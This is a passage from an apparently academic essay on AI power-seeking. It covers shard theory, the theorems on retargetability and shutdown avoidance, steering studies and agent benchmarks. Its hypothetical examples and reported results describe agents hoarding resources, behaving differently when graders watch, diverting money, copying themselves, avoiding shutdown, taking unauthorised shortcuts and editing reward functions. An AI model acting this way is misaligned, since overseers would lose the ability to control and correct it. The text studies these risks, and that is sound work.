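Thorstad also doubts that an agent's behaviour under swapped values reveals much about real agents. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these four values to the four actions, 18 make a crime the best choice. That is three in four, as in the corridor, but nobody would conclude that this person narrowly escaped becoming a criminal. People learn their values instead of getting them at random, and the values of an AI system that can learn them from reasonably well-chosen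 training may be just as far from random. Counting possibilities can mislead in the same way in machine learning. Nearly all functions that perfectly fit a set of training examples give wrong answers on new examples, yet trained networks often get new examples right.

Retargetability removes part of this objection. A developer can move the reward from one room to another, and the trained learner changes as a result, so the swaps in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem need not be imaginary changes of character. A later theorem by Krakovna and Kramár also concerns trained agents. But the count cannot yield a forecast without information about how often developers choose each setting, which retargetability does not provide.

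Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more general defence, replying to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney considers an agent whose goals are unknown, and compares situations by the range of probabilities that the agent could give to each possible outcome. If one situation allows everything that another does and something more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the range is wider in every direction, as it might be with extra money or computing power, the agent is almost certain to choose that situation.

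Many pairs of situations cannot be ranked in this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two powers. It can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leave each of the others at 1/6. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers to rule it out, because it is then certain to be satisfied, compared with a probability of 5/6 under the other option. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's probability, because 1/2 is better than 1/3. Predicting which power an agent will want therefore requires some knowledge of its goals. Tarsney concludes that the tendency to seek power is real but may have little predictive value, except where agents have a good chance of almost absolute power, which nearly any goal would favour.

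This reply defends part of the instrumental convergence thesis but gives little support to the behavioural view. Tarsney assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, and the spare-machine agent does not do this once conditions change. Tarsney also does not claim that the goals of real systems resemble random draws.

### A tendency in one system across many circumstances

One can avoid counting reward functions by looking at how a single system behaves in many circumstances. Carlsmith prefers to define power-seeking by planning, but in a footnote he sketches an argument of this kind that doesn't mention goals or plans. He credits Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, for discussion of it. Suppose a system's behaviour promotes a certain type of outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances, and gaining power would promote the same type of outcome in some new circumstance. If one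 should expect the behaviour to generalise to the new circumstance, then one should expect the system to gain power there.

For example, an agent may have finished its jobs in a thousand data centres, despite slow networks, full disks and failing machines. The next data centre gives administrator rights to anyone who asks, and those rights would help the agent finish its jobs. If the argument is right, the agent will ask for them.

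Carlsmith admits that much of the argument depends on the assumption about generalisation, though he finds it plausible for systems trained in enough different circumstances. The spare-machine agent shows how the assumption can fail. It also finishes jobs reliably, but it uses one command that happens to work everywhere, and it has no routine for asking for administrator rights. A record of success in varied circumstances supports the prediction much better if success required the system to vary its behaviour.

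He adds that the argument is weaker if developers trained the system to produce the outcome without any power-seeking that they could observe. It then matters how far training against observed cases also removes unobserved ones. In the original data centre, a spare machine raises the average reward from 0.7 to 0.9. Suppose graders deduct 1 whenever they notice an unauthorised spare. If they notice a fraction q of the spares, reserving earns 0.9 − q on average, so training still reinforces the habit if q is below 0.2. If the graders notice every spare on weekdays and none at weekends, an agent that can tell the days apart will learn to reserve spares only at weekends. The agent would appear to be hiding from the graders, although it need not represent them at all.

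Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue more boldly that learned heuristics may be enough for dangerous power-seeking in future systems that surpass people at virtually all intellectual work. A critic might object that such a system could run on many competing heuristics, each active in certain contexts, and so never pursue power without limit. They reply that a system can fall short of perfect rationality and still respond to what is useful. Training selects heuristics for their usefulness, and power is useful for so many purposes that the surviving heuristics may well include dangerous ways of gaining it. They expect such systems to plan, but offer this argument in case the systems don't. They draw a comparison with people, many of whom would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely. For some of these people, the cause might be a learned association between power over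 others and getting what they want, rather than a plan.

The argument shows little more than a possibility. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung support it with Turner and colleagues' theorem, which concerns optimal policies, and heuristics may be far from optimal. Training also selects heuristics that are useful in training, and no system has been rewarded there for taking over a country. A dangerous acquisition of power would have to develop from smaller habits that were rewarded, such as asking for more access than a task needs or keeping passwords after the task is finished. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that such systems may tend less toward extreme power than planners do, and that nobody has yet confirmed this in complex environments.

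### Fires, lucky investors and persistent agents

If gaining power counts as seeking it, the definition seems to include far too much, such as a forest fire or an investor who becomes rich by luck. Defenders of the behavioural view therefore need further conditions, and each one brings their definition closer to one based on goals.

Requiring reliability excludes the investor who gains money by luck. If 1,024 people each make ten investments that are no better than coin flips, on average one of them will win all ten. That person has gained a great deal of money, but the same method will not reliably gain more. Turner and colleagues' definition already excludes such cases, because it is based on the average power of the situations an action may lead to. Requiring reliability does not exclude a fire, however, because fire spreads very reliably wherever the wood is dry.

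One might also require a variety of routes, which would exclude a standing order that moves money into a savings account every month, since it is reliable but works in only one way. Fires would still meet this requirement, because they spread through undergrowth, through treetops and by sparks that the wind carries across roads.

Fires differ from agents in how they respond to obstacles. A fire throws sparks whether or not a firebreak stops it on the ground, whereas an agent might open a second account because the operators refused its first request. Requiring a change of method in response to an obstacle excludes the fire, but it also excludes the agent that acquires spare machines out of habit, which defenders of the behavioural view wanted to include. Levinstein and Rushing take a similar condition, pursuing a fixed end by varying means, to be the mark of planning.

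Even so, an agent can sometimes respond to obstacles without having a goal. Training could teach it a series of fallback routines, such as trying a second account if the operators refuse a request, then splitting the request into smaller ones if that fails. The agent would look persistent whenever an obstacle resembled those in its training, even if it did not represent what the requests were for. It would have no routine for an unfamiliar obstacle, whereas an agent with a goal could look for another way to achieve it.

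| System | Gains power reliably | Uses several routes | Changes route when blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky investor | No | No | No |
| Forest fire | Yes, given fuel | Yes | No |
| Habitual spare-machine agent | Yes | No | No |
| Agent with fallback routines | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the obstacle is familiar |
| Planner that needs power for its goal | Yes | Yes | Yes, often even if the obstacle is new |

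The behavioural view can therefore exclude fires without requiring goals, provided the system need only respond to familiar obstacles. If the view also requires sensible responses to unfamiliar obstacles, it requires most of what Carlsmith means by planning. Which condition is appropriate depends on what one wants to know. Reliability is enough for estimating how many machines other users will lose under present conditions, but judging whether a new limit on reservations will hold also requires knowing how the agents respond when it blocks them.

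Retargetability would not work as a substitute for these conditions. It restricts only settings that favour the outcomes with less power, so a process with no such settings meets it trivially. A fire qualifies, because no setting makes it leave dry fuel alone. So does a procedure that ignores reward and picks one of the four rooms at random, since it goes right three times in four under every setting. Turner and Tadepalli stress that picking an outcome at random differs from picking an action at random, just as driving to a randomly chosen destination differs from turning the steering wheel at random. A learner that picked a passage at random would go right half the time. The random chooser must therefore be able to reach whatever it picks, but it has no lasting preference for any outcome, so it seems odd to call it a power-seeker.

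Researchers who measure power-seeking in current AI models tend to describe it in terms of aims, even when they judge it from behaviour. *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark for leading models, sets tasks in which gaining power is useful but not strictly necessary, and gives agents explicit information about their permissions and resources. Its judges ignore whether an agent finished its task and "prioritize intent over success". *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, classifies an action as power-seeking if the agent primarily aimed at more control, influence or surplus resources than it needed for short-term survival. Whether an attack counts as power-seeking or self-preservation therefore depends on whether the agent already had plenty of resources or needed them to survive.

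Such rules make intent easier to judge, because an observer can check what an agent needed and what it had permission to do. But an agent that habitually attacks whenever it meets a weaker neighbour, because training rewarded it for attacking, will sometimes attack when it has plenty. An observer who judges by the agent's circumstances will classify that attack as power-seeking, just as if the agent had planned to dominate its neighbours.

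## The view that reinforced habits can become a drive for power

Some researchers expect that an agent with a habit of reserving spare machines may come to want machines. It would then look for ways that training never taught it to get them, and would keep looking even where machines no longer helped with its jobs. The idea comes from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022 on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety discussion site. Turner and colleagues had already proved the theorems about optimal policies and retargetability, but Turner came to think those theorems describe trained systems badly.

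Shard theory began as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses friendship as an example. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time, these thoughts form a lasting influence on the person's decisions, active only in certain contexts. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard. *Shard Theory*, an overview from the research group Team Shard, aims to explain, for AI as well as people, how the rewards a learner receives relate to the values it ends up with.

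### How a baby comes to want juice

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who drinks some juice. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens whatever the brain was doing just before. The baby learns a simple rule of grabbing and drinking juice that is in front of it, and this rule does nothing when no juice is in sight.

Meanwhile the baby learns to predict its surroundings and soon has a rough model of the room, including things it can't see. One day the baby has juice behind it, knows this from its model, and happens to turn round. Seeing the juice triggers the old reflex, the baby drinks, and the reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab. After many repetitions, the baby turns round whenever its model includes juice behind it.

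Reward also strengthens rules that use predictions, such as making any movement that the baby expects to bring juice into view, which is already a crude form of planning. By then other rewards have built other shards, including one that draws the baby towards friendly adults. A baby that kept turning from the juice to the adult and back would reach neither, so learning favours plans that the baby can carry through. Pope and Turner describe the choice between plans as a kind of bidding. The juice shard makes the baby more likely to follow plans that it expects to lead to juice, other shards do the same for other plans, and the situation determines which shards are active.

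Values may also affect which plans come to mind. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope gave the example of someone thinking about how to get their mother out of a burning building. They immediately think of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that would also get her out by throwing her body from the building. A shard for gaining power could similarly make an agent think first of plans that need extra machines.

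The psychology behind this account is open to question. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* finds that shard theory's emphasis on context fits research on some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain. These influences may make values less tied to specific contexts than the theory suggests. If something similar happens in AI systems, a liking for power might extend beyond the situations that formed it.

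### Reward as a cause of values

In the juice example, reward makes the baby want juice rather than reward itself. Turner argued in 2022 that the same is true of most AI systems that learn from reward. Suppose a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin, and delivers reward by pressing a button. While the robot works, its network represents rubbish and bins, so reward strengthens computations about them. The robot may later work out that pressing the button would change its network, but no thought about the button has ever led to reward, so the robot has no motive to press it.

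Turner argued that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for earning reward. This was a reply to the objection that training selects systems that earn high reward, and should therefore produce systems that aim at reward. If a game gives reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the game, then training selects for reaching red objects as much as for earning reward. A system might come to value power for the same reason. If having a spare machine nearly always preceded reward, then training selected for having spare machines too.

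The pseudonymous writer gwern disputes Turner's claim about reward and thinks a broad range of learning algorithms do produce systems that aim at reward, according to the forum question *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?*. Turner (2025), in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, stands by his main claims but considers such systems more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that a system could not know about reward early in its training, so thoughts about reward would come too late to become its main motive. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Some of that text describes clever AI systems as trying to maximise reward, and the models may come to act out this stereotype.

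Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that prefers reward to finishing its task. He cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards editing its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Many models do cheat on tests of their code, but Turner thinks they are trying to pass the tests rather than to get reward. One reader replied that some models now seem to "want" to solve the task so much that they try tricks that training never rewarded, and called this a very weak form of optimising for reward.

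Turner's correction also applies to power. The baby had to build its idea of juice from experience, but a language model starts reinforcement learning with a detailed idea of what money, access and computing power can do. If the thought "more machines would be useful" comes before the model reserves a machine, reward can strengthen that thought directly. A desire for power could therefore form without all the stages in the juice example.

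### Turner's argument for intrinsic power-seeking

In November 2024, Turner applied this reasoning to AI agents in an essay he posted on the forum as TurnTrout. He wrote that agents might intrinsically prefer power-seeking, in addition to any reasons they have to seek power as a means. He uses "power-seeking" broadly enough to include an agent that raises money because its user asked it to. The dispute is about whether an agent would come to seek power for itself.

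The argument's first premise, which few would dispute, is that people will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably. The second is that this process will reinforce and generalise behaviour that completes tasks reliably. Much of the argument depends on how far that behaviour generalises. But the agent that reserves spare machines learned to send one command at the start of a job, and nothing in the way it learned would lead it to collect money or passwords.

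Turner then assumes that AI systems will complete many tasks by gaining power, so training will repeatedly reinforce behaviour that gains it. This is plausible for an agent that negotiates contracts or earns money online. For other tasks, it depends on how heavily training penalises gaining power. If a finished job earns a reward of 1 and 30% of jobs fail without a spare machine, a spare adds at most 0.3 to the expected reward. An agent that loses 0.4 for taking a spare would therefore learn to go without.

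The last and most disputed premise is that the computations reinforced by training, which Turner calls "subshards", favour gaining power for the AI's own sake and not just for the user's benefit. On his own site, Turner writes that they "likely" do, while in the forum version he writes that there is "a decent chance". If the other premises hold, the conclusion is a forecast in the first version and a serious possibility in the second. The forum wording fits the argument better, because Turner shows how such a preference could arise but not that training would favour it over the intended one.

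Turner supports the last premise mainly by arguing that the two motives often earn the same reward. An agent that wants machines for itself and an agent that wants them only for the current job both reserve machines. If the episode ends when the job does, their rewards are identical, and training may strengthen either motive. The motives can be told apart only if the episode continues and somebody checks whether the agent returns its machines. Turner therefore hopes for training methods whose feedback depends on both the network's internal activity and the agent's behavior. He sees a parallel in sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which he thinks grew because raters approved of it.

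An argument Turner made about reward in 2022 also supports the premise. If training covers many kinds of task, it strengthens a thought that helps with all of them everywhere, but strengthens a thought about mazes only in mazes. Power is also useful across many kinds of task. Suppose an agent trains on 100 kinds of task and extra computing power helps with 50 of them. Reward then strengthens an interest in computing power in 50 kinds of task, and an interest in any particular result in perhaps one. But, as Turner cautioned, such training selects equally hard for simply doing the tasks.

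### From small excesses to a drive

Turner imagines a weak and a strong version of the result. In the weak version, an AI system reserves extra computing power for experiments "just in case" and buys slightly more than it needs. It negotiates so aggressively that it damages useful relationships, and it diverts a little of the money it earns for its user into its own Bitcoin wallet. Turner calls this annoying and wasteful but not dangerous, and closer to a statistical bias than to a plan. Each decision except the Bitcoin transfer could be an innocent mistake.

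In the strong version, the system copies itself to other computers "just in case" something happens to its original weights. It might explain that its current hardware could be interrupted, and that a small backup would help it serve the user. Turner compares this to motivated reasoning in people. The system might care about people and believe that it is doing what they want, yet keep finding reasons to take more power. This behavior doesn't require a secret plan to gather power for a long-term goal.

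The weak version could gradually become the strong one as a planner places more value on spares themselves. As before, a planner that values only finished jobs reserves a spare when the failure rate p is above the price c. If the planner also values having a spare at w per job, it reserves one when p + w > c. With c = 0.1 and w = 0.05, this added value changes its choice only where p is between 5% and 10%, and most observers would take the planner for a cautious agent. With w = 0.5, it reserves a spare even if machines never fail and spares cost four times as much.

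This planner already wants machines, however slightly, so the formula doesn't show when a habit becomes a want. The juice example is more helpful. A baby that grabs juice on sight is acting on reflex, but one that turns around because its model places juice behind it has begun to use what it knows to get juice, which is wanting in at least a modest sense. A software agent would be doing the equivalent if it looked for another way to reserve a spare machine when the usual command failed. An agent that has only ever used one command couldn't have learned to do this, whereas one that got machines in fifty different ways may have learned what those ways have in common. The variety of an agent's training is therefore a better warning sign than the number of machines it has reserved.

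*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves with a simple example that even a small mistake about what is worth wanting can have large effects. An agent waits in an ordinary state until it can move to a state that is only a means, reaches a goal from there, and then has to wait again. If the wait lasts 100 steps on average, and the correct rewards are −1 for the means and 20 for the goal, an agent that keeps repeating the cycle gets 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. If the reward function wrongly gives the means a reward of 1, a twentieth of the goal's reward, the cycle yields 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, but staying at the means yields 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there for good, and its correct reward is −1 per step, the worst result possible.

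If the means is holding a stock of machines and the goal is finishing a large job, this agent hoards machines and does not finish the job. Marklund and colleagues attribute such errors to the way developers learn reward functions from human choices. People often choose an outcome because of what they expect it to lead to, but common methods treat it as something they value in itself. A rater who approves when an agent gains machines, because machines are useful, could teach it to value machines for their own sake. The proof is about a flawed reward function, though, and they do not show that an agent trained with a correct one would make the same mistake inside its own network.

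### Two predictions and a deadline

Turner used his argument to predict that agentic systems would be easier to steer towards seeking power than towards other goals. He also predicted that they would seek power in situations unlike those in their training, but in ways that don't seem to belong to a larger plan for gaining power. He called these predictions vague, but said that if they failed, it would be at least some evidence against his argument. They cover AI systems built within three years of the essay, or by November 2027.

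Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, came closest to testing the prediction about steering. They tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model from Meta, show 50 different behaviours. For each behaviour, they recorded the network's internal activity on 100 examples that called for it and 100 that called for the opposite or for something neutral. The difference between the average activity on the two sets is called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the network's activity while the model writes pushes it towards the behaviour without changing its weights. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100. Compared with simply telling the model how to behave, steering raised the scores for power-seeking, hallucination and sycophancy the most.

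This looks like a success for Turner, but the comparison with prompting may exaggerate it. Developers train chat models to refuse requests to behave badly, which would lower the score for prompting and make steering look better by comparison. Under steering, misaligned behaviours averaged 71.3, well below the 90.8 for personality traits such as extraversion. Steering also made answers much less coherent and relevant. Finally, Bas and Novak scored what a chat model wrote, whereas Turner's prediction is about what agents do. The model, Llama 3.1, also came out before his essay.

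Results of this kind also depend on how researchers write their examples. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that some behaviours could not be steered, and that models were easier to steer towards an answer when it appeared in a particular position. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared 36 datasets and found that steering works best when the examples shift the network's activity in about the same direction. Power-seeking might therefore rank high because its examples happened to resemble one another.

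Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, steered models by adding a sentence or so of text, and tested them on 76 written scenarios about behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, copying oneself and gaining privileges. The Qwen3-30B Instruct model proposed or endorsed such behaviour in 81.69% of its answers when the text encouraged it to protect its ability to act, and in 2.82% when the text demanded openness and obedience. The gap was less than half as large for the version without instruction training. The simplest explanation is that instruction training makes models follow instructions in general, including those about power. Hoscilowicz did not include other goals for comparison, so the result cannot show that steering works differently for power than for other goals.

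To test the prediction properly, researchers would need to give agents real tools, steer them towards power and towards several other goals with equal effort, and count the actions they take. None of these studies did that, so the prediction remains unresolved.

There is better evidence on how agents behave when gaining power would help with a task. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Making the official procedure impossible to complete raised the number of runs with shortcuts from 4 to 37 out of 210. Most agents that took a shortcut had tried the official procedure first, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic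 planning against users' intentions.

Turner predicted the absence of a larger plan, but another part of the experiment counts against his explanation. In two versions of each task, the rules allowed the shortcut, but it helped with the task in only one. The models took it in about 8% of runs when it helped and about 0.5% when it didn't. An agent that wanted resources for their own sake should have taken them in both versions. A pure habit should also have persisted when the shortcut was useless, as in the devaluation experiments with rats. The models mostly behaved as if the shortcut was a means to complete the task. However, not all of the shortcuts involved gaining resources, and a weak liking for resources could easily go unnoticed in so few cases.

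*SysAdmin* found similarly low rates. Its judges flagged 51 of 2,800 completed tasks for power-seeking, and 40 remained after a correction for false alarms. Part of Turner's prediction is that the behaviour occurs outside the training distribution, but neither benchmark can establish that it did, because outsiders don't know what situations developers used in training.

### Whether wanting power as a means is any different

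In a comment on the forum version, gwern objected that intrinsic and instrumental drives are effectively the same. Any good agent that faces unpredictable tasks will keep some savings and buy a little extra computing power, just as people buy insurance, even if it can't say what the extra is for. If parts of its network "want" power for its own sake, that may simply be how the agent carries out a sensible policy. At some level an agent has to stop reasoning and act. A muscle contracts when a nerve signals it to, without any reason of its own, yet the movement still serves the person's purpose. On this basis, gwern thought both of Turner's predictions had already come true.

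Another commenter asked Turner about this and posted a paraphrase of his answer. Turner said that gwern had it backwards. He described the subshards as pieces of circuitry, not small agents with desires, and said that the agent as a whole has an intrinsic desire for power. The agent seeks power for its own sake, so the subshards do not carry out a drive that some broader plan calls for. Gwern replied that this answer made no sense without rereading many of Turner's posts.

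Gwern is right that a preference for extra resources is weak evidence of an intrinsic drive. Running out of machines usually does more harm than having one too many, so a good planner will request too many more often than too few. But where spare machines are useless, as in the reliable data centre, an agent with an intrinsic drive would still keep them, unlike a good planner. A third commenter suggested that an agent might overestimate the value of power because gaining it has worked so often. That agent would also keep too many machines, but it should cut back once it learned that they were useless.

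Gwern argued that current models are easy to steer in general. This doesn't confirm the prediction that models are easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and it suggests how that prediction could fail, since a model that follows every instruction equally well has no particular leaning towards power.

### What kind of thing a shard is

Critics have also questioned whether shard theory explains anything. One complained that it is neither a theory nor a hypothesis, and mainly restates the common assumption that neural networks are sets of heuristics. Pope and Turner estimate that most shards optimise only as much as a bacterium or a thermostat does. The critic argues that shard theory largely fails to address the interesting problem of how such simple parts combine into an agent that pursues goals.

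Another critic found the opposite fault in the later stages of the account. The account begins with simple rules, such as going to a diamond when one is nearby, and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another. The critic said that if the theory was meant to explain how a set of heuristics becomes an agent, it only replaces one unexplained agent with several smaller ones inside its head. Turner conceded a substantial gap. He had begun to write out how planning with shards might work, but stopped developing the theory and turned to experiments.

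The gap matters for power because simple shards are enough for the weak version of Turner's argument, but the strong version requires a system that can invent reasons for copying itself. Shard theory explains how simple shards develop into such a system only through the few steps of the juice example. Whether planning eventually replaces shards altogether is a separate question.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asked whether a shard is a policy, a goal that applies only in a certain context, or something else. Krakovna said that without a definition, nobody can tell whether the theory conflicts with more traditional accounts, since a shard might turn out to be a small agent with its own goal that only some situations activate. Turner answered that an informal theory can still make predictions that others can check, and that experiments had brought him closer to a precise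 definition. Until someone supplies one, it will be hard to say whether a given agent contains a shard for power or just many separate habits that gain it.

### A theorem that assumes a learned goal

The exchange arose from a formal argument in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023), which starts where shard theory is vaguest. Krakovna and Kramár assume that training gives an agent a goal, and ask what the agent will do in a new situation. They consider the set of all goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. If a coin always lies at the end of a game level, for example, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end. They then assume that training picks one goal from this set at random.

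In the new situation the agent can either shut down or move to states that it can visit again and again. Neither shutdown nor any of these states occurred in training. Suppose there are nine such states, each one step away, and the agent can stay in any of them for good. Suppose the agent also weights each step at 80% of the one before, so that staying in a state forever is worth five single visits. If its goal values shutdown at 10 and each of the nine states at 1, staying is worth only 5, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the values of shutdown and any one of the nine states makes shutting down worth 1 and staying in that state worth 50, so the agent stays there. The swap affects nothing that happened in training, so the new goal fits the training equally well.

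Every goal that favours shutdown thus has nine counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least nine goals in ten lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With n states of this kind, the proportion is at least n/(n + 1). Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about retargetability uses the same counting, but here it covers only goals that fit what the agent did in training. Tarsney points out that all such theorems are limited to goals that add up separate rewards for each moment. A goal such as keeping a promise, which depends on what happened earlier, doesn't naturally take that form.

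Turner objected to the assumption that agents learn goals of this kind, and said he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on his own theorems about power. He cited an experiment in which a simulated mouse learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the mouse tended to go to that corner and also to approach cheese, more strongly when the cheese was close. Turner had predicted roughly this by asking which motives reward would have strengthened. Goals that fit the training can assign any value to places the mouse has never been, so a goal picked at random from among them would almost never produce this behavior.

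Krakovna agreed that the set of goals doesn't predict behaviour in general. The theorem predicts only that the agent will avoid shutdown, which most of the goals favour even if they differ in other ways. Krakovna also thought the motives Turner described were goals in a broader sense, and would often make power useful. Another participant added that an agent can act as if it were maximising a reward function even if no part of its network stores one. Turner replied that one can nearly always find such a function after seeing the behaviour, and that the test is whether the assumption predicts behaviour beforehand. He accepted that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but still thought the assumptions were unlikely to be true of real systems.

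Researchers could test the two arguments against each other by training agents only on tasks in which extra resources and continued operation never affect the reward, then offering the agents both resources and a way to avoid shutdown. If such agents learn goals at random from those that fit their training, most of them should still avoid shutdown. Turner's argument gives no reason to expect this, since reward would never have strengthened habits that gain power.

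## When a trained policy has a goal, and how to test for one

Krakovna and Turner disagreed partly because they meant different things by a goal, and the same ambiguity affects the whole dispute about power-seeking. Carlsmith's definition covers an agent only if it has objectives. Shard theory predicts that habits will turn into wants, but nobody can check that prediction without deciding what counts as wanting. Philosophers offer two main accounts of what it is to have a goal. Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal if people can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with that goal. The stricter, representational account requires something inside the system that stands for the outcome and guides the system's behaviour.

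### Goals as a tool for prediction

Dennett called this method of prediction "the intentional stance" and set it out in a 1987 book of that name. You could predict a chess program's next move by tracing the current through every circuit or working through the code line by line, but it is far quicker to assume that the program wants to win, knows the rules and will pick a good move. These assumptions leave out most of the detail and still give the right predictions, which for Dennett is enough to make it true that the program wants to win.

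In an earlier essay, Dennett told of a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The complaint was a good guide to how the program would play, although the tendency came from parts of the program working together and not from any rule about the queen in the code. If Dennett is right, an AI system could want computing power in the same way, even if no part of it represents computing power.

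Two descriptions fit the training log of the agent that reserves spare machines. One is that the agent wants to finish its jobs and believes that machines often fail. The other is that it reserves a spare at the start of every job. The second description is shorter and stays accurate in a data centre where machines never fail, so by Dennett's answer this agent has no goal. For an agent that has learned fifty ways of getting machines, "it wants machines" is shorter than a list of the fifty routines. If that description also predicts a fifty-first way that training never rewarded, Dennett would have no reason to deny that the agent wants machines.

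In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued against judging minds by behaviour by imagining a machine that holds typed conversations by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Whenever the user types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. His argument against behavioural definitions of intelligence applies equally to behavioural definitions of goals. A machine could run a data centre from a table that lists a command for every situation, including every refusal, price change and notice about failure rates. An observer would predict its commands well by assuming that it wants jobs finished, even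 though it only looks up each command in the table.

Such a table would be impossibly large. If an agent receives one of ten messages at each of thirty steps, the table needs 10³⁰ lines, far more than a network with a trillion weights could hold. A network that responds sensibly to that many histories must be using something more compact, and a defender of Dennett can argue that using something so compact and flexible counts as pursuing a goal. This argument is weaker when the tests are small, because a few hundred routines may be enough to make a network look purposeful in the thousand situations that testers try.

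Behaviour can also mislead us about which goal a system has. Arghal, Chen and colleagues point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) that an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal, and that an agent with bad goals may behave well when that serves those goals. Inferring preferences from choices also requires assumptions about how the agent chooses. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for agents that ignore distant consequences or choose inconsistently. An agent that keeps a spare machine after its job has ended may value having machines, or it may look only one step ahead and overlook the bill.

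### Goals as something inside the system

A planner for finishing jobs has an internal state that represents a finished job, and it picks the action it predicts will lead to one. According to the representational answer, the planner has a goal because it works this way, and Block's table has no such state. But it is hard to say what makes a state represent something.

Even the simple habitual agent raises the problem. Its stored value for reserving a spare machine matches the average reward that followed and guides its choice, so in a loose sense the value represents how much reward reserving brings. But nothing in the agent represents a spare machine or a finished job. If the stored value is enough for a goal, then nearly everything that learns from reward has goals, and the representational answer no longer separates habit from planning.

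The parts of a neural network aren't labeled, so researchers look for representations with a probe, a small program that they train to predict some fact about the situation from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity carries information about that fact. But a powerful probe may itself compute the fact from information scattered through the activity. Arghal and colleagues tried to recover the layout of a grid from the activity of a language model that was navigating it. On one size of grid, a simple linear probe identified 39% of the cells correctly, and a more complex one about 76%. Whether one concludes that the model represents the grid therefore depends partly on which probe one trusts.

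A system can also contain information that doesn't affect its behaviour. The wear on a shoe, for example, carries information about how its owner walks but doesn't steer the walking. Many researchers therefore also require that changing the supposed representation changes the behaviour. A network that learned to play Othello meets this condition. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activity, and when they altered that activity, its predicted moves changed to match. Dennett would partly agree, since he thought that an internal state's role in regulating behaviour is what makes it a representation. Both answers then lead to experiments in which researchers change one thing and check whether the behaviour changes too.

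### A causal definition

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on such experiments. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose a new price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

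Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, moves the way it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse chooses right, which brings it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 for choosing left.

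Now the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse moves opposite to its choice 75% of the time. Choosing left now gives the mouse a better chance of reaching the cheese, 0.70. If the mouse switches to left once it has had time to learn about the ice, then it was going right because of where that led. Putting the cheese mostly on the left should have the same effect.

A further experiment shows whether the mouse wants to be on the right for its own sake or only to get the cheese. The experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, then changes the ice again. The mouse keeps adjusting to the ice if it likes the right-hand square itself, and stops if it cares only about cheese.

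The same two experiments work on the spare-machine agent. In some data centres the old reservation command obtains a machine, and in others only a new command does. An agent that uses whichever command works is responding to what its actions bring about. The experimenter then repeats the test where machines never fail, so a spare makes no difference to the job. If the agent's goal was only to finish its jobs, its choice of command no longer depends on which one works. If its goal is to have machines for their own sake, it still uses the working command. The habitual policy sends the old command everywhere, so it isn't an agent under this definition.

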